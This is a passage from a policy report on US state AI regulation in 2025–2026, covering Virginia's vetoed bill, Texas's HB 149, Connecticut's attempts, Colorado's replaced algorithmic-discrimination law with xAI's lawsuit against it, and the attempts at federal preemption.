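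Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) that its "rigid framework" did not allow for how fast AI was changing and put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". He added that many laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and the use of data. His complaint about small firms had a basis, since the bill gave them no relief, but he could have sent it back with an amendment to exempt them. Andrews (2025) mentions this option in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. The House sustained the veto on April 2. An override needed two-thirds of both chambers, and the bill had never come close to that.

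Youngkin also pointed to his 2024 executive order on AI and the accompanying task force. The order set standards for state agencies, so it did not help people whom a private landlord or employer had turned down. Maldonado answered that the state needed rules in legislation that "don't expire depending on who's in office" (Washington Examiner, *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*, 2025).

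After the veto, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for state AI laws, told Andrews that he hoped lawmakers would take up the issue again. Kara Williams of EPIC said her group was pleased, and that other states should not repeat Virginia's mistakes. Maldonado's concessions had not won over Republicans or business, and the loopholes had led EPIC to oppose the bill, which the Chamber of Commerce also opposed.

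### Where "nearly $30 million" came from

Several accounts of Youngkin's veto say the bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gives the number in the middle of summarizing his veto message, so a reader could easily take it for his, but the message contains no figure. The R Street Institute credited the number to the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition.

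The coalition's own chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, gave a figure ten times as large. In *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025), he wrote that complying could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. CIO Dive reported the same amount from the coalition's February analysis.

Kovacevich also valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. Seventeen percent of that, the same percentage Ball took from the European cost study, is $290.7 million. Applying the 17% only to the 10% of AI that the study assumed to be high-risk gives $29 million, or "nearly $30 million".

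The match could be a coincidence, but it would explain both numbers. If it does, neither is a good estimate for Virginia, because the European law differs from HB 2094 and the value of a state's AI sector is not the same as what its businesses spend on building and using AI.

### Texas: the first bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican representative, circulated a draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in October 2024 and filed it as HB 1709 on December 23. Before he filed it, 24 people at free-market groups, including Americans for Tax Reform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, criticized the draft in a letter, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reproduces. They called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model" and argued that its costs would fall hardest on small companies, which would favor the largest ones.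 They also objected to its weak protection for open-source AI and suggested that Texas copy Utah's lighter law instead.

The bill that Capriglione filed partly addressed the complaint about size with a broad exemption for small businesses. It also included a "sandbox" program in which companies could test systems without meeting all the rules.

In January, Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that Texas's HB 1709 was by far the most aggressive AI regulation in America with a serious chance of becoming law. He compared it with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to develop and to harms above $500 million, while HB 1709 applied to models of any size and extended its duty of care to distributors such as cloud companies. HB 1709 would also have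 created a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council with power to issue binding rules on "ethical" AI.

Ball's best criticism was of the open-source exemption, which covered an open model only if nobody used it as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Developers cannot control how people use a model that anyone can download, so the exemption would have protected very few of them.

Ball also doubted that a Republican could sell the bill as a model for red states just after Donald Trump had won an election promising deregulation. Capriglione defended it in February, telling Pluribus News that there were "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability", including biased algorithms and censorship. He had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which gave him a conservative ally when critics accused him of importing blue-state law. But The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push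 to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* reports that the bill never reached a House committee.

### Texas: the law that passed

On March 14, 2025, Capriglione replaced HB 1709 with HB 149, which kept the title but dropped the framework. The director of the legislature's technology caucus said the new text better reflected feedback from various groups over the previous few months, according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

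The Texas law drops the provisions on high-risk systems, consequential decisions and impact assessments. Instead, it bans developing or deploying an AI system to encourage self-harm, violence or crime; infringe constitutional rights; produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes; or discriminate unlawfully against a protected class (Ferraro and Saber, 2025, *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*). Each ban depends on intent, and some apply only if the forbidden purpose is the system's sole purpose. State agencies have further duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and may not use AI for social scoring.

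A disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. In the hiring example, the gap between 30% and 18% would violate the Texas law only if the attorney general could show that the employer or the vendor meant to disfavor the second group. The law would not require either company to check for such a gap.

| | Colorado's 2024 law | Virginia's HB 2094 (vetoed) | Texas's HB 149 (enacted) |
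|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Systems that assist in a consequential decision and could change it | Systems whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision | Any AI system developed or deployed for a banned purpose |
| Unintended discrimination | Covered, if unlawful | Covered, if unlawful | Not covered |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after a substantial modification | Before first use and before a significant update | None |
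| Small businesses | Fewer duties below 50 employees | No exemption | No broad exemption |

In Texas, a single complaint, which need not be sworn, allows the attorney general to demand information about an AI system. According to Ferraro and Saber, that can include its purpose, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, its performance measures and its safeguards. An impact assessment under the earlier bills would have recorded much the same information. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to keep the answers ready, so a cautious business might write something like an assessment anyway, though it would not have to check for discrimination or tell applicants anything.

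The fines are much larger than Virginia's, reaching $12,000 for a violation that a company can cure and $200,000 for one that it cannot. Capriglione told the IAPP that an insurer whose tool wrongly refused 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each refusal. At the $80,000 minimum for uncured violations, that would come to $400 million. Such a total is very unlikely, because a company has 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue, and it has a defense if it discovered the problem itself or substantially followed NIST's framework. Mistaken refusals would not meet the test of intent either.

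Critics of the first bill welcomed the rewrite. Adam Thierer of R Street called it "a sensible course correction" but had doubts about a clause on political viewpoint discrimination. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation testified for HB 149, saying it gave industry clear rules and protection from a "litigious hellscape".

Others thought the new bill had dropped too much. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Pluribus News that it was "far more minimalist". The most important objection came from Kim Miller of MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, whom CIO Dive quotes as saying that the bill doesn't require anyone to make sure a system is not producing discriminatory effects. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, liked the bill's attention to real harms but told The Texas Tribune that it needed to let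 citizens sue.

Texas's HB 149, the lighter law, had a higher estimated cost to the state than Virginia's HB 2094. The Tribune put the cost of HB 149 at $25 million and 20 new staff, 12 of them in the attorney general's office. Virginia's attorney general had expected to need three more people, at $425,475 a year, to enforce HB 2094. The Texas figure includes work that Virginia did not plan, such as running the sandbox, but investigating complaints one at a time also requires staff.

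### Connecticut

In Connecticut, the main obstacle was Governor Ned Lamont, who belonged to the same party as the bill's sponsor, James Maroney. Lamont's veto threat ended Maroney's 2024 bill, and Maroney tried again in 2025 with another bill numbered SB 2. At a hearing in late February, Lamont's commissioner for economic development, Dan O'Keefe, told Maroney, "I think we're too early here." Maroney replied that many people now wished they had acted earlier on social media. He later called the hearing "a little spicy", according to Pluribus News.

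Nine groups signed a letter supporting the bill, including the Connecticut AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and the state conference of the NAACP. They called it "a welcome step" toward transparency and asked for stronger protections. EPIC also signed, days after attacking Virginia's bill, so its objection in Virginia was to the loopholes, not the general approach.

The Connecticut Senate passed a stripped-down version 32 to 4, a far wider margin than in any Virginia vote. Lamont again threatened a veto, and the bill did not become law.

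Connecticut, Maroney's state, finally passed a law, SB 5, in 2026. It requires disclosure when AI is used in employment decisions but imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Applicants can therefore learn that a tool assessed them, which was the information missing in the Workday case, but they and their lawyers still have to find out whether the tool discriminates.

### The other states

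Besides the other states on Ball's list, Hawaii and Vermont had bills on high-risk AI or algorithmic discrimination in 2025. None of these bills had become a comprehensive law by July.

Some of the bills were stricter than those that got further. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that at least four states were considering rules "considerably stronger" than Colorado's. Consumer Reports endorsed New Mexico's HB 60. The bill's sponsor, Democrat Christine Chandler, said she would have preferred a federal law but that states could not wait for Congress. She worried about unchecked algorithms in a state with many Native American and Hispanic residents, and called the warnings about innovation "a red herring" meant to scare legislators.

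By early March the bills faced broad opposition. Vice President Vance had warned against overregulation, venture capitalists and free-market groups were campaigning against a patchwork of state laws, and some state officials agreed with O'Keefe that it was too soon. Supporters had little time to respond, because most of the legislatures on Ball's list were due to finish their sessions by May or June. Colorado lawmakers were already negotiating changes to the law that lawmakers in the other states had copied.

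## Colorado's replacement law and the push for federal preemption

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Within a month of signing it, Polis said in a joint statement with Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser that they wanted to revise the law and "minimize unintended consequences". The state took almost two years to revise it.

### Two years of delay

Members of the task force that reported in January 2025 disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of reasonable care, the exemption for small firms, and whether a company should have time to fix a violation before the state sued. In late April, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the law and abandoned it about a week later.

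On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. Lawmakers ended their session without doing so. In August, Weiser called the law "really problematic", and Polis called a special session, partly to address it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, lawmakers could agree only to delay the effective date to June 30, 2026.

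### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Weiser in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four main arguments:

- **Free speech:** the law would force xAI to change what Grok says about contested subjects such as racial justice, and to publish statements it would not otherwise make.
- **Interstate commerce:** the law applies wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, so it regulates work done entirely in other states. xAI has no offices in Colorado.
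- **Vagueness:** the definitions of "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" are so unclear that they invite arbitrary enforcement.
- **Equal protection:** the law forbids some discrimination but exempts efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

In its speech claim, xAI treats the law as a rule about Grok's answers, although the law's duties concerned decisions about jobs, loans and the like. xAI replies that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting, which xAI says made Grok a high-risk system. That supports Ball's complaint that the law reached general-purpose models. But a developer was responsible only for "intended and contracted uses", so xAI's responsibility would have depended largely on what it had sold Grok to do.

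The commerce claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states and refused to treat a state law's effects on other states as automatically unconstitutional. The equal protection claim overstates the diversity exemption, which companies were free to ignore.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's executive order on the subject in December 2025. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent "unintentional disparate impact", much the same objection that Polis had raised when he signed it. In its complaint, the department added that deployers would have to correct unequal results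 that no court had found unlawful, and would do so by adjusting their systems according to race and sex.

That is a real risk. In the Denver hiring example, a company that noticed the gap between 30% and 18% might raise the scores of the second group, which could be illegal. But it could also stop scoring applicants on unbroken careers, or show that the trait matters for the job. Employers have faced the same choice under federal law since *Griggs* in 1971.

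The court has not ruled on any of this. Colorado agreed to a pause, and on April 27 a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to begin any enforcement, including investigations. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same session and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As written, it also bars Weiser from ever pursuing companies for violations that occur before the pause ends.

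### What replaced the law

When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill in that year's session to amend the law. Five weeks later, on May 14, Polis signed a replacement that Rodriguez had again sponsored. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* attributes the replacement to both the lawsuit and long pressure from industry, and says the bill passed both chambers overwhelmingly.

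Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used in decisions about individuals. The bill applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system assists in a consequential decision and could change it | The output is more than a minimal factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome |
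| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after a substantial modification | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Notice | Before the decision, with reasons if it goes against the person | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days if it goes against the person |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable |
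| Liability | No new right to sue; older claims remain | The same, with fault under state discrimination law divided between developer and deployer |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that cure violations and follow a recognized framework | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to cure a violation, until 2030 |

The new law would still cover the Denver company, because its tool ranks applicants and the ranking affects who gets an interview. But the company would no longer need a risk-management program, an impact assessment or an annual review. It could notify all 400 applicants with a prominent link on the application page. It would still owe an explanation to each of the 304 people it turned down. A company with 30 employees would also owe explanations to the applicants it rejected this way, since the new law has no exemption for small firms.

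Neither the company nor its vendor would have to look for the gap between the two groups or report it to the attorney general. The 2026 legislature thus removed the main thing Colorado had added to existing discrimination law.

The law makes it easier to hold vendors responsible after discrimination occurs. It states that a developer can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws when a customer uses its product as intended, and it voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. Workday has argued in the California case that it makes none of its customers' hiring decisions. That argument alone would not get a vendor out of a case in Colorado, though the vendor could still dispute its share of the fault.

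The replacement law protects general-purpose chatbots more than the original did. It exempts a chatbot if no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer who pastes résumés into a chatbot to rank them probably intends such a use, so the law would cover the employer, but the chatbot's maker would usually have no duties to the employer.

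The legislature widened the law in a few places. Employees now count as consumers, as do people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there, and the law covers some differences in price. But it no longer covers legal services, and it exempts most health care providers and health insurers, except when they act as employers. The hospital algorithm that Ball discussed would therefore be almost entirely exempt, and a Colorado hospital using such a program would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

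The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Virginia and Texas had both planned for far more staff.

### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left some details to Weiser, including what it means for a tool to "materially influence" a decision. His office published draft rules on August 11, 2026 (summarized in Byte Back, 2026) and a revised draft on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26.

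Under the October draft, the state would presume that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen its output and reached a consistent result. The employer could rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree. That is true, but only the employer knows how its recruiter reached a decision, so without a presumption the state would rarely be able to prove influence. The statute expressly allows the attorney general to create one.

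The Chamber also objected to a rule in the draft requiring deployers to name every source of the personal data they used, including data brokers, courts and former employers. It wanted the rule to require only categories, such as "public records". A category would not help a rejected applicant much, because she needs to know which database is wrong about her. However, deployers could name every source only if they knew where their vendors and their vendors' suppliers had found the data, and the Chamber had good reason to say that many could not trace it.

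The Chamber's other main complaint was about the time to comply. Weiser's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but such a statement is not binding, and the Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Technology and banking groups made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

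EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but wanted stronger rules. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", the same objection EPIC had made to Virginia's bill.

Weiser adopted the rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, but they were not yet final in early December. In the text Staney quotes, the presumption now applies whenever the deployer reviews a score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or during the decision, regardless of whether the decision matched the tool's output. The Chamber had asked the state to remove the matching test, but removing it broadened the presumption. An employer can now offer a decision that went against the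 tool's advice as one kind of evidence in rebuttal.

This largely avoids the loophole in New York City's law. The Denver recruiter looked over the ranking, so Colorado would presume that it influenced her. To rebut that, her employer would need evidence that she had analyzed substantial other information, with enough time, expertise and authority to do so. If she had done that for 400 résumés, the tool would have saved her little work.

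The rules also give an employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist". Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's ADMT rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request for an injunction. If November 19 counts as final adoption, the deadline is December 17. The Clearinghouse docket showed no such request as of November 16.

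xAI may need to rewrite its complaint, since the new law contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption, the targets of its equal protection claim and the Justice Department's. It could still argue that the required documents compel speech, or that "materially influence" is too vague. It would first have to show that the law applies to Grok at all, because a developer's duties now depend largely on whether it offers a product for consequential decisions.

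### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered the use of AI as well as its development. It explicitly covered "automated decision systems", including software whose scores or recommendations materially influence human decisions, so it would have blocked Colorado's law. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like anything else, such as those against discrimination, which Ball and Omaar considered sufficient.

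Capriglione, Maldonado and Maroney all opposed the moratorium, which would probably have blocked much of even Capriglione's lighter Texas law. Senator Cruz, who had begun investigating FPF in April, led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, where supporters tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Cruz's role links the moratorium to the dispute over Colorado-style bills but does not show that those bills caused it. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many about deepfakes, chatbots or the most powerful models. The moratorium was aimed at all of these. Republican leaders tried to revive preemption in the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed again.

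In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, Trump cited Colorado's law as an example of excessive state regulation and claimed that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results". The claim has some basis for predictions that someone can check, since a lender that altered its default forecasts to equalize groups could make them less accurate. It makes less sense for a résumé ranking, which depends on a choice about which traits to reward.

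An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Trump's order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. It did not distinguish between laws on developing AI and laws on using it. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the department's intervention in xAI's case to this order and to the legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

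Under that framework, Congress would bar states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The second restriction could apply to Colorado's new law, because an employer who ranks applicants by hand does not have to notify them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also worked on a preemption draft in 2026. A federal law limited to AI development would leave most of SB 26-189 in place, since the businesses that use AI are responsible for its notices, explanations and human reviews. The requirement that developers give their customers documents would be more likely to be preempted.

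### Ball in the White House and afterward

Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser in April 2025, two months after his essay on the state bills. He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, which directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. The executive order later used that idea to threaten broadband funding. Ball was in government while Congress debated the moratorium, but the timing alone does not show that he or his essay had any part in it.

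He left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation, which had published his criticism of the Texas bill. Later in 2025 he proposed his own preemption plan in *Hyperdimensional*. It was narrower than the moratorium and offered supporters of regulation a requirement that the largest AI developers disclose how they managed serious risks. In return, states would temporarily lose the power to pass certain kinds of AI law, including laws against algorithmic discrimination. Ball therefore still opposed Colorado's approach, although he now accepted some federal rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

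By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden Colorado's law, which was still due to take effect on January 1. But the attorney general could not enforce it because his office had agreed in xAI's case to pause enforcement.
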